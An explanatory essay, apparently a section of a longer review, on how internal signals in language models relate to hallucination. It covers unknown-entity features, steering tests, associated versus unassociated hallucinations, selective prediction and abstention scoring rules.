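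A role-play instruction can also turn the default of declining to answer back on. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary case study in which Haiku was told to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know, although it answers correctly without that instruction. Features for role-playing as a child had boosted an "I don't know" feature. A checker would therefore be wrong to treat this reply as proof that the model didn't know the answer.

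### Keeping the feature within its natural range

Strong steering might change a model's behavior through a mechanism that the model never uses on ordinary text. Che and Li tested this on the features from Ferrando and colleagues. They first reproduced the steering effect on 400 questions about unknown names. Gemma 2 2B declined to answer 33% of the questions without steering and 79% when the unknown-entity direction was added at a strength of 400. The older scoring method, which searches replies for stock phrases, would have given 92% instead of 79%.

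They then looked at how far the steering had moved the feature. On another 400 questions about unknown names, the feature's score was below 16 about 95% of the time and never above 32. Steering pushes it to about 118. Che and Li therefore set the feature at the last token of the name to a chosen value:

| Value of the unknown-entity feature | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.0% |
| 15.5, high but natural | 38.5% |
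| 118, as under steering | 49.0% |

The natural value made a difference of 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2, so there may have been no effect. Even the extreme value had much less effect than the original steering, presumably because steering also changed every token after the name. A natural change at all those tokens might have more effect than at just one.

Another test used pairs of names for the same thing, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and BFP4F for a video game. Across 500 pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when the question used the common name. Copying the entire hidden state at one token from the common-name question into the rare-name question recovered 10.6 points of that gain, while copying only the known-entity feature recovered none. The hidden state at that token therefore contained what the model needed to answer more accurately,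 but the known-entity feature did not.

A small, well-targeted edit can have a large effect. Che and Li found a direction for refusing an instruction and, at a single token, set the value along it to its average on prompts that tell the model to refuse. Refusals rose by 29 percentage points.

### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li also measured how much of the difference in behavior between known and unknown names a feature accounts for. They paired questions about unknown names with questions about known ones and swapped internal values between them. For Llama 3.1 8B, they used a difference direction instead of an autoencoder feature. This direction runs from the average hidden state for known names to the average for unknown names. Llama declined 120 of 400 questions about known names and 299 of 400 about unknown names, a difference of 179.

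Installation copies the value from the unknown-name question into the known-name question. Llama then declined 280 of the known-name questions, 160 more than before. Installation therefore reproduced 160/179, or 0.89, of the difference. This fraction measures how far the value is sufficient to produce the behavior.

Removal copies the value the other way, to measure how much the behavior depends on it. Llama declined 287 unknown-name questions after removal, down from 299, so removal eliminated only 12/179, or 0.07, of the difference.

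In a rescue test, researchers first change an earlier layer so that the model declines less often. They leave that change in place, restore the original value at the later layer, and measure how much of the behavior returns. In Llama, the earlier change cut the number of declined questions from 299 to 249, and restoring the later value raised it to 262, recovering 13/50, or 0.26, of the loss.

The strengths for all the cases were:

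| Model and signal | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown-entity feature | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Gemma 2 2B, known-entity feature | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |
| Gemma 2 2B, difference direction | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, difference direction | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-70M, 147 grammar features | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The last row comes from a task in which a very small model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The nurse" and "The nurses". It shows that a set of autoencoder features can score highly on all three tests. (The scores also depend on how researchers write the new values into the hidden state. Another method gave 0.80 for installation and 0.56 for rescue on the same features.)

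In Llama, adding the value makes the model decline, but removing it changes very little. Redundancy would explain this, because if any one of several signals is enough to make the model decline, removing one still leaves the others. Gemma's difference direction shows the reverse pattern, which would be expected if declining required several signals together.

The results for the two published features are less certain than they appear in the table. Che and Li had only 148 pairs for Gemma, and the 95% interval for installing the unknown-entity feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature might account for a third of the difference or for none of it. They also made the change at only one token. Removing the direction for refusing instructions at one token reduced refusals by 6 percentage points, while removing it at every layer and token reduced them by 45. The weight edit by Ferrando and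 colleagues is closer to removal at every layer and token, and Che and Li's results do not contradict it. Gemma may well use the unknown-entity direction across many tokens and layers, but the dramatic steering results are poor evidence of how much a single feature affects answers to ordinary questions.

### Detecting a fake name and declining to answer

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked whether the direction that detects a fake name is also the one that makes a model decline to answer. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matched questions about real ones. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000. Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

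They then measured the angle between a detecting direction and a refusing direction, both built from the weights that turn the last hidden state into token scores. The detecting direction favors cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The", and the refusing direction favors openings such as "cannot". The angle was about 83 degrees, a cosine of 0.12, so a push of 15 units along the detecting direction moves the hidden state only 1.8 units along the refusing one. Across four models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20.

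The angle alone is weak evidence, because in a space with 2,304 dimensions almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. Many different directions can also detect the same thing. Galeone and colleagues built another detecting direction from the difference in average hidden states. It was about 83 degrees from their first, although both separated fake from real almost perfectly. They tested whether the angle predicts how easily a behavior can be steered and concluded that it doesn't. Llama 3.2 1B had a similar angle and declined every question about an invented thing.

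In the steering experiments, adding the direction built from average hidden states made Gemma decline less often, even though that direction detected fake names perfectly. Multiplying one autoencoder feature by up to 50 did not change how often Gemma declined, although that feature was active on 88% of the fake names and none of the real ones. But steering with the direction built from opening words cut made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%, so detection and control were not completely separate.

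Galeone and colleagues then turned that direction 15 degrees toward the refusing direction, so the same push moves the state about three times as far along it. On 115 new questions, the model's rate of declining rose from 40% to 73% for obviously fake names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, such as a nonexistent treaty. The model wrongly declined one of 55 questions about real things. They didn't test the unrotated direction on the same questions, and the two directions performed about equally well in a small earlier trial, so the rotation may have contributed little.

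The perfect detection score also needs qualification, because the test was small and many of the fake names look fake. The size of a name's input vector, before any layer had processed it, correctly classified 83% of the names. But one attention head also distinguished obscure real things from well-known ones with an AUROC of 0.993, which suggests that the model responds to more than odd spelling. Even so, detecting that a name like Norlandia is fake is much easier than detecting that an answer about France is wrong.

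### Other models and other methods

The detection result has held up in a larger model. Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* repeated the search in Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model, and the best single feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814. An ordinary probe scored 0.887, but the difference could be due to chance. Using features to control the model's behavior was less successful. According to Che and Li, steering one feature did not improve the match between the model's confidence and its accuracy, and deleting several features increased hallucination.

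A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's example in base Gemma, which hasn't been trained to decline to answer. The experimenter added 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin to the Batkin prompt. Adding them at twice their normal strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the most likely answer. At five times their normal strength, the probability fell to 1.6%. These features presumably include facts about Jordan as well as familiarity, so "basketball" isn't a surprising result. Deleting them from the Jordan prompt did about as much damage as deleting the same number of random features.

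*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) found a similar weakness in features chosen because they predict errors on multiple-choice questions. If a feature drives an answer, a stronger push should usually have a larger effect. The effect grew steadily with the strength of the push in only 51.8% of 8,256 feature-question pairs, compared with 46.6% for random active features.

Some attempts at control have gone better. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder found directions linked to made-up facts about unknown names and could change that behavior with little disruption to the rest of the model's output. In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues used the difference between known and unknown questions during training, so the model doesn't need steering while it runs. They report that the method reduces hallucination, including on subjects outside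 its training data.

These mixed results matter less for separating good answers from bad than for preventing bad ones. A program could read the known-entity feature and warn the user about an answer even if changing the feature had no effect. Che and Li obtained the AUROC of 0.874 with this feature, although swapping it had almost no measurable effect. Interventions are needed to find out whether the feature affects the model's answers, and so whether strengthening the signal would prevent the error.

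### Familiarity and truth

A model can be wrong about things it recognizes, as in the earlier example of Freddie Mercury's birthplace. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports a real case. When Gemma was asked in Arabic which city the Eiffel Tower is in, its most likely answer was Dubai, at 32%. Adding the features for that prompt to a prompt about an invented tower raised the probability of Dubai from 2.8% to 7.5%. The features strengthened whatever the model associated with the name, and here the association was wrong.

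Ferrando and colleagues separately looked for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones, using only questions that a chat model had attempted. The best one in an older Gemma model is active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that a fire's cause is still under investigation. Its activation just before the model began answering separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. This is well above chance, but it means that in about a quarter of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the feature ranks the two in the wrong order.

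## Wrong answers that come from the same recall as right ones

The best evidence for the shared-mechanism argument comes from errors about people and things that a model recognizes. A model that has learned a lot about Barack Obama may draw on that knowledge in the same way whether its answer is true or false. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated these errors from others and found that probes detect them poorly.

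Cheang and colleagues give the example of Chicago, which many documents mention alongside Obama. A model can use that association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of", which they count as true, and "Barack Obama was born in the city of", which they count as false. (Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught law in Chicago, so "taught" would make a better example.) When a model has learned nothing about a person, as with their "Brenda Johnston", it may give a city such as Portland that has no connection to the name.

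The Chicago answer is an associated hallucination, a false answer that depends on what the model has learned about the subject of the question. The Portland answer is an unassociated hallucination, which doesn't depend on such knowledge. If hidden states mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something, they should look similar for true answers and associated hallucinations, and different for unassociated ones.

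### Sorting errors by blocking the subject

Cheang and colleagues had two models complete 12,293 sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Geva and colleagues had earlier described how a model recalls such facts. Early layers gather information about the person at the tokens of the name, attention in the middle layers carries it to the end of the sentence, and the upper layers extract the answer.

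The researchers therefore blocked attention from the name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M, it is

JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

where H is entropy, which is higher when probability is spread over more answers. The divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical and, measured in bits, 1 when they have no answer in common. If blocking the name lowered "Chicago" from 0.8 to 0.1 and raised "Boston" from 0.2 to 0.9, the divergence would be about 0.40.

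The cutoff was the average divergence for correct answers. Hallucinations above it counted as associated and the rest as unassociated. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its hallucinations were associated. The share was 14% for Mistral-7B-v0.3.

### Detection and popularity

For each kind of error, Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 false answers and tested them on 200 of each. They also tried signals that need no access to hidden states. The AUROCs for LLaMA were:

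| Signal | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Answer probability can't detect associated hallucinations, because the model gives these false answers about the same probability as true ones. It detects unassociated hallucinations well, because a model with no information about someone spreads its probability over many possible names or dates. The last-token probe gave similar results for Mistral, scoring 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones.

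The mix of errors depends heavily on how well known the person is, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated hallucinations. In the most popular group, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated hallucinations therefore made up about 1% of the errors about obscure people but 29% of those about popular ones. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, a test made up mostly of obscure names will make a detector look better than it is in use.

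The AUROC of a single score on a mixed set is the average of its AUROCs for the two kinds of error, weighted by each kind's share of the errors. A score that matched the AUROCs of both last-token probes would get 0.89 if 16% of the errors were associated errors and 0.86 if 29% were. When Cheang and colleagues trained probes on both kinds together, the AUROC fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8, which is lower than either calculated value.

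### Training the model to refuse

Cheang and colleagues also trained LLaMA to refuse questions it had answered wrongly and to keep its correct answers. After training on unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of new questions that had led to such hallucinations, but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so its refusals did not separate associated hallucinations from correct answers.

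A model trained instead on associated hallucinations refused to answer only 33% of new questions that had led to associated hallucinations, and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones. The researchers suggest that associated hallucinations have too little in common for the model to learn a general rule.

Still, at those rates, the first kind of training would help on the full set of sentences, raising the share of correct answers among the questions the model still answered from 29% to 51%. But associated hallucinations would make up 43% of the remaining errors, up from 16%, so further filtering with similar signals would be harder.

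### How much the labels explain

The study's labels partly depend on the mechanism it compares. The researchers sorted errors by how much the answer depended on the name, so a probe that measured only this dependence would tend to do well on unassociated hallucinations even if it detected nothing about truth.

The cutoff affects the other result too. Every associated hallucination depends on the name more than the average correct answer does. Suppose half the correct answers fall below the cutoff, and the other half have the same distribution above it as the associated hallucinations. Treating greater dependence as more suspicious then gives an AUROC of

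0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

Some of the 0.69 may therefore come from the sorting rule, so the real separation may be weaker. A fairer test would compare associated hallucinations with correct answers that depend just as strongly on the name.

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention must have a large effect on associated hallucinations because of how they chose those hallucinations. As a separate check, they corrupted hidden states at the name and at the last token. Both changes strongly affected correct answers and associated hallucinations, but affected unassociated hallucinations much less. This is good evidence that the same parts of the model matter for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but those parts could still contain different values in the two cases.

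Taken at face value, an AUROC of 0.69 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.72) means weak separation. By the upper bound on AUROC given earlier, a value of 0.69 requires a total variation distance T of at least 0.21 for these hidden states. At a cutoff of 0.5, the probe flagged 60% of associated hallucinations and 32% of correct answers. Few people would want to rely on such a detector, but if these figures are right, the same-signal premise is false.

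The last-token probe read only the final layer, and other layers may contain more information. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) followed errors through the layers of very small models. When a prompt used "bank" to mean a riverbank, one model's hidden state began close to words about rivers and drifted toward words about finance. If associated hallucinations develop this way, a probe that compares layers might do better.

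The study is also narrow. Both models date from 2024, have seven or eight billion parameters, and had only the initial training on text before these experiments. They completed sentences about four kinds of fact, and the researchers did not ask the models how confident they were.

### Making a misleading association stronger

Researchers who create the associations themselves don't have to sort the errors afterward. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people with six facts each, such as a birth city and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined a fact, roughly as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Otherwise, the fact was random.

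The detectors tested on small language models trained on these profiles included probes and measures based on output probabilities. Some worked well when ρ was 0, but most did badly when it was 0.9. Refusal training also worked less well as ρ rose. The models refused fewer questions about unknown people and recalled fewer facts about known ones, and models with a billion parameters had the same trouble as models with 100 million.

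Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in larger models by counting how often the subject of a question and the model's answer appeared together in Wikipedia articles. For questions with the most overlap, most detectors did little better than chance on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. GPT-5's stated confidence was also higher when the overlap was greater. These results are less conclusive than the controlled ones, because questions with high overlap may differ in other ways.

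The controlled experiment supports part of the shared-mechanism argument, because it shows that a strong misleading association can keep many detectors from distinguishing false answers from true ones. But the same type of model, trained in the same way, produced the answers at every value of ρ. The pattern in the training data made the errors hard to detect, so a shared mechanism alone can't explain the detectors' failure.

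### Errors in reading and arithmetic

The probes in Wang's study of financial questions did a little better on confident errors, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.77 on FinQA. This may be because FinQA questions come with a document. The model has to find figures and calculate with them, so most of its errors probably don't come from a false association learned in training.

Wang sorted the confident errors by comparing the model's reasoning with the correct calculation. In computation errors, the model had all the right figures but applied the wrong operation or made a slip. Probes separated these from confident correct answers with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.74, while a trained combination of output signals reached 0.50 to 0.56. In selection errors, the model missed a figure it needed, perhaps by reading the wrong year. Probes scored 0.66 to 0.76 on these, and 0.74 to 0.81 on answers with the wrong sign.

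The kind of error may explain some of the difference from Cheang and colleagues' results, but the evidence is thin. The best probe for associated hallucinations, at 0.69, was nearly as good as the weakest probe for the financial questions. Selection errors seem closest to associated hallucinations, since the model picks a plausible item connected to the right company, but probes detected them about as well as they detected computation errors. The studies also used different models and tasks, and even a probe on an untrained network scored about 0.63 on the financial questions.

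### Knowing the answer and getting it wrong

A model can also give a false answer when it knows the true one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three models each trivia question six times and counted an answer as known if the model got it right every time. They then changed the prompt in mostly ordinary ways, such as adding an instruction to be accurate, and the models got 4% to 14% of the known answers wrong. Llama-3.1-8B first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

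Simhi and colleagues checked the labels by steering the models. They added the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers at 48 attention heads. This corrected 13–21% of errors on trivia answers labeled known, depending on the model and prompt, but only 5–7% of errors on those labeled unknown. Steering can't supply a missing fact, so we would expect this gap if the labels were mostly right. Some of the "unknown" answers that steering corrected may have been facts that the model had stored but didn't produce in six attempts.

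The steering direction is the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers. Adding it turned some wrong answers into right ones, so at least some of that difference seems to affect what the model writes. Even in the best case, though, nearly four in five errors on known answers remained.

Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known answers were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Methods that rely on certainty handled these errors much worse than other errors, while probes did only slightly worse. Probes trained with one style of prompt worked almost as well with the others. The experiments provoked these errors by changing prompts, so errors in ordinary use may differ.

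More capable models have the same problem. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions in which a model must choose which of two similar scientists matches a description. Each description fits both scientists except for one decisive fact. The researchers also asked the model directly whether that fact applied to each scientist, to check whether it had the information needed to choose correctly.

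| Model | Errors, less reasoning | Both facts known | Errors, more reasoning | Both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 61% | 6.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 55% | 10.6% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 78% | 3.2% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 58% | 10.3% | 53% |

The "both facts known" columns give the share of errors in which the model answered both direct questions correctly. Supplying profiles of the two scientists nearly eliminated the errors, leaving none in six of the eight setups and an error rate of at most 3.4% in the others. Gemini helped to write the questions, so its low error rate may not be fairly comparable with the other models' rates.

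Hu and colleagues suspect that these errors come from narrow associations, such as one between a person and a particular award or institution, but they could not inspect the training data to confirm this. A simple preference for famous people doesn't explain the errors, because every model made fewer errors on the 61% of questions where the wrong scientist was the more famous one than on the rest.

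Most internal signals did poorly on this task. On questions where Llama-3.1-8B knew the relevant facts, detectors that used its hidden states had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.73, and measures of uncertainty had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.59. A program that compared the answers with the scientists' profiles reached 0.93. A checker without the profiles could ask the model about each scientist separately and see whether the answers contradict its original choice. Hu and colleagues suggest a similar check but leave testing it to future work.

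### Removing the misleading words

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a better way to detect these errors. In one example, a model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The description mentions Warner Bros. Records, which fits both musicians, and says the person had no connection with the All-Stars, which rules out Clapton. The model picks Clapton anyway, possibly because it links the record label more strongly with him.

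Wrong answers cannot be identified by the strength of such a link. Tong and colleagues had a model describe both candidates and counted how often it mentioned the relevant phrase. The rates for the two candidates differed by an average of 34 percentage points on questions the model got wrong and 32 on those it got right. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that a model can rely on strong associations for both true and false answers.

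Removing an influential phrase affects right and wrong answers differently. The detector first neutralizes each key phrase in turn to see which ones affect the model's choice most. It then removes an influential phrase and repeats the test on the others. If the original answer was wrong, the model often switches to the correct one once the misleading phrase is removed. If the answer was right, removing the phrase that supported it tends to leave the model without a clear choice.

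A classifier trained on these changes had an AUROC of 0.910 on questions where Llama-3.1-8B knew the facts, compared with 0.73 for the best detector based on hidden states. Without further training, it scored 0.931 on similar questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. On school mathematics it scored 0.747, below the 0.806 of a detector based on hidden states. Tong and colleagues suggest that mathematical errors often build up over many steps, so removing one phrase reveals less.

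This is strong evidence against the claim that errors from ordinary recall can't be detected. A probe uses the hidden states from one run, while this detector uses the same model's responses to altered questions. Getting this extra information requires many runs per question and, in the method's main form, a second candidate answer for comparison.

### Errors that rephrasing corrects

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sorted errors by whether changing the wording, instructions or sampling settings could lead the model to the right answer. They call an error a semantic illusion if any such change produces the right answer, and a confabulation if the model keeps giving wrong answers without expressing uncertainty. Of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, 62% were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. In the remaining 2%, the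 model never got the answer right but expressed uncertainty at least once.

The distinction between correctable and persistent errors predicts which ones existing methods can fix. Seven published uncertainty-based methods corrected, on average, about 30% of the correctable errors they detected but only 4% of the persistent ones. The methods were given only the original question, so the difference does not simply follow from the definitions.

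Persistent errors were, however, no harder to detect than correctable ones. The same seven methods missed 34% of persistent errors and 36% of correctable ones. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", the persistent share fell from 36% to 4%, because the model expressed uncertainty at least once on most of those questions. The methods missed half of the persistent errors that remained.

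Methods that used internal states detected persistent errors better than correctable ones. This is compatible with the results on associated hallucinations, because a persistent error can come either from a firmly learned falsehood or from having learned nothing about the subject. Cheang and colleagues found errors from missing knowledge easy to detect. The label also depends on how many paraphrases the researchers test, since testing more can change a label from persistent to correctable but never the reverse. In these experiments, the labels became fairly stable after about ten paraphrases.

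## Selective prediction: does declining to answer remove the errors?

A system that can't correct an error may still be able to withhold it. In selective prediction, the system answers only when a confidence score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains, for example by replying "I don't know". Abstaining on every question would remove every error, so the test of selective prediction is how many right answers it withholds along with the wrong ones.

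### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the notation of *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026),

coverage = P(g(x) = 1)

selective risk = E[ℓ | g(x) = 1]

where g(x) is 1 if the system answers question x and 0 if it abstains. The loss ℓ can simply be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

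Suppose a system has ten answers, six of them right, and sorts them by confidence. Each row below shows what happens when the system gives that answer and all the answers above it, and withholds the rest.

| Answer | Confidence | Result | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.90 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.80 | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
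| 5 | 0.70 | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.60 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.45 | Wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 8 | 0.40 | Right | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.25 | Wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.10 | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

Stopping after six answers removes three of the four errors and loses one right answer. Removing the last error means stopping after three, which loses half of the right answers. Selective risk can rise as coverage falls. It goes from 17% at six answers to 25% at four, because the confident mistake makes up a larger share of the answers that remain.

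If the score were unrelated to correctness, the expected selective risk would be 40% at every coverage. Withholding four answers would remove, on average, 1.6 errors and 2.4 right answers. The same-signal premise implies this constant expected risk for any score that a checker computes from the signal. So if selective risk reliably drops below the overall error rate when a system abstains, the premise is false for the signal the system used.

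A well-calibrated score can still be useless for choosing which answers to withhold. The ten confidences average 0.6, which matches the share of right answers. A score that gave 0.6 to every answer would match it too, but would provide no way to rank them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives an extreme example, a model that assigns every possible text the same probability. This model contains no information about the language, yet it meets the calibration condition in the paper's theorem. Conversely, halving all ten confidences would ruin their calibration but keep their order, so every coverage and risk in the table would stay the same.

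A system can usually lower its risk by answering fewer questions, so comparing two methods requires equal coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that studies of models trained to abstain often ignore this. Such a model gives a single pair of coverage and risk, while a method with an adjustable threshold gives a curve. The paper therefore adjusts the threshold until both methods have the same coverage, then compares their risks.

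*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school science questions. One was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and the other came from asking the model to check its own answer. At 80% coverage, selective risk was 36.9% with the first score and 27.1% with the second. If a user could accept only 10% errors, the model would be able to answer 0.9% of the questions with the first score and 46.3% with the second.

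### Chow's rule

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of declining to classify to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 derived the best trade-off between the cost of mistakes and the cost of declining. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs d. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should therefore answer when 1 − p is less than d, or equivalently when

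p > 1 − d

If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.5 for declining, the threshold is 0.5, and the system in the table should give its first six answers. Its penalty is then 1 for its one mistake and 2 for declining four times, a total of 3. The total would be 4 if it answered everything and 5 if it declined everything.

Chow's rule depends on calibration because it compares a probability with a fixed threshold. With the halved confidences, the highest score would be 0.475, and the system would decline all ten questions.

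### A scoring rule that rewards declining

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. The system in the table would get 6 points for answering everything and 5 for stopping after six answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

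They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and scoring it to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it, so abstaining is the better choice exactly when confidence is below the stated threshold. It is Chow's rule with d = 1 − t. At t = 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, and the system in the table now gets 2 points for answering everything and 4 for stopping after six answers. At t = 0.9 a mistake costs 9 points. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

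Exams such as India's JEE also deduct points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. The less familiar part of the proposal is to state the threshold in each question's instructions. Kalai and colleagues argue that one model could then perform best at every threshold, whereas developers have to guess how cautious to make the model when the penalty is unstated.

The company article on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini slightly higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

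The newer model's coverage was 48% and its selective risk 54%, compared with 99% and 76% for o4-mini. If o4-mini had declined questions at random until its coverage was 48%, it would have got only about 12% of all questions right. The newer model got 22% right at that coverage, so it probably declined mostly where it would have been wrong, though the models may also differ in what they know. Even so, more than half of the answers it did give were false. (OpenAI estimated in *Introducing SimpleQA* that about 3% of the test's questions or reference answers are themselves faulty.)

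### Agreement and semantic entropy

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so the probability of a particular wording is an awkward measure of confidence in the answer. A common alternative is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree.

Semantic entropy, which came up earlier as a rival to probes, is a refined version of this that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024. It groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "the city of Paris" count as one. If a share pₖ of the answers falls in group k, then

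semantic entropy = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

If seven of ten answers mean Paris, two mean Lyon and one means Nice, the entropy is about 1.16 bits. It would be 0 if all ten meant Paris and 3.32 if all ten meant different cities. The system abstains when the entropy is too high.

Declining to answer when repeated answers disagree works well for arbitrary guesses. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and it gave dates in January, June and July. His birthday is actually in autumn. But when they asked it ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 every time. Both answers are wrong, and with only two distinct answers the entropy can't exceed 1 bit. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that spells the word out before answering, counted reliably.

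A mistake that the model repeats in every sample has an entropy of 0, the same as an answer it knows. Farquhar and colleagues accepted this limit and designed their method to detect errors that change from sample to sample. On Wang's FinQA questions, a firm that declined to answer whenever the samples disagreed would still be wrong on 15–23% of the questions it answered.

Unanimous agreement can guarantee a right answer under much stricter conditions. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener showed in 2010 that a selective system can avoid all errors while its coverage approaches 100% as its training data grow. In their setting, the data contain no mistakes and the true rule is on a finite list. The system keeps every rule that fits the data and answers only when all of them agree. The true rule is always among those kept, so a unanimous answer must be right.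 Agreement among samples from a language model doesn't guarantee a right answer, because the samples may all be wrong.

### Koriat's experiments on human confidence

People's confidence has a similar weakness. The psychologist Asher Koriat gave participants general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and asked how sure they were of their choices. Those who chose the more common answer were more confident than those who chose the other one, even when the more common answer was wrong. Koriat called this the consensuality principle in a 2008 paper.

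His explanation resembles agreement among samples. A person brings several considerations to mind, chooses the answer most of them support, and feels more confident the more they agree. People draw on much the same considerations, so the answer that is common in the population also tends to have more support among each person's considerations.

A small calculation shows how this affects selective prediction. Suppose each consideration favors Sydney over Canberra as Australia's capital with probability 0.7, and each person thinks of three. The probability of choosing Sydney is

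0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

so 78% of people are wrong. Now suppose that only people whose three considerations all agree give an answer. Coverage falls to 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37%, and 93% of those who answer say Sydney. Declining has raised the selective risk from 78% to 93%. If the common answer had been the right one, the same policy would have lowered the risk from 22% to 7%.

Confidence generally predicts correctness because most ordinary questions are ones that most people get right. In a 2012 paper in *Science*, Koriat paired participants' answers after the fact and took the more confident answer from each pair. This improved accuracy on ordinary questions and reduced it on questions that most people got wrong.

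Language models learn from what people write, so they may pick up popular mistakes and the confidence that goes with them. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* also tested the Qwen model on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. At 80% coverage, asking the model to check its own answers lowered the risk from 44.4% to 39.5%, about half the improvement on the science questions. Using the total log-probability of the answer instead lowered it to 37.5%. The smaller improvement from self-checking is what we would expect from Koriat's results, but the two collections also differ in other ways.

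### Abstention in current models

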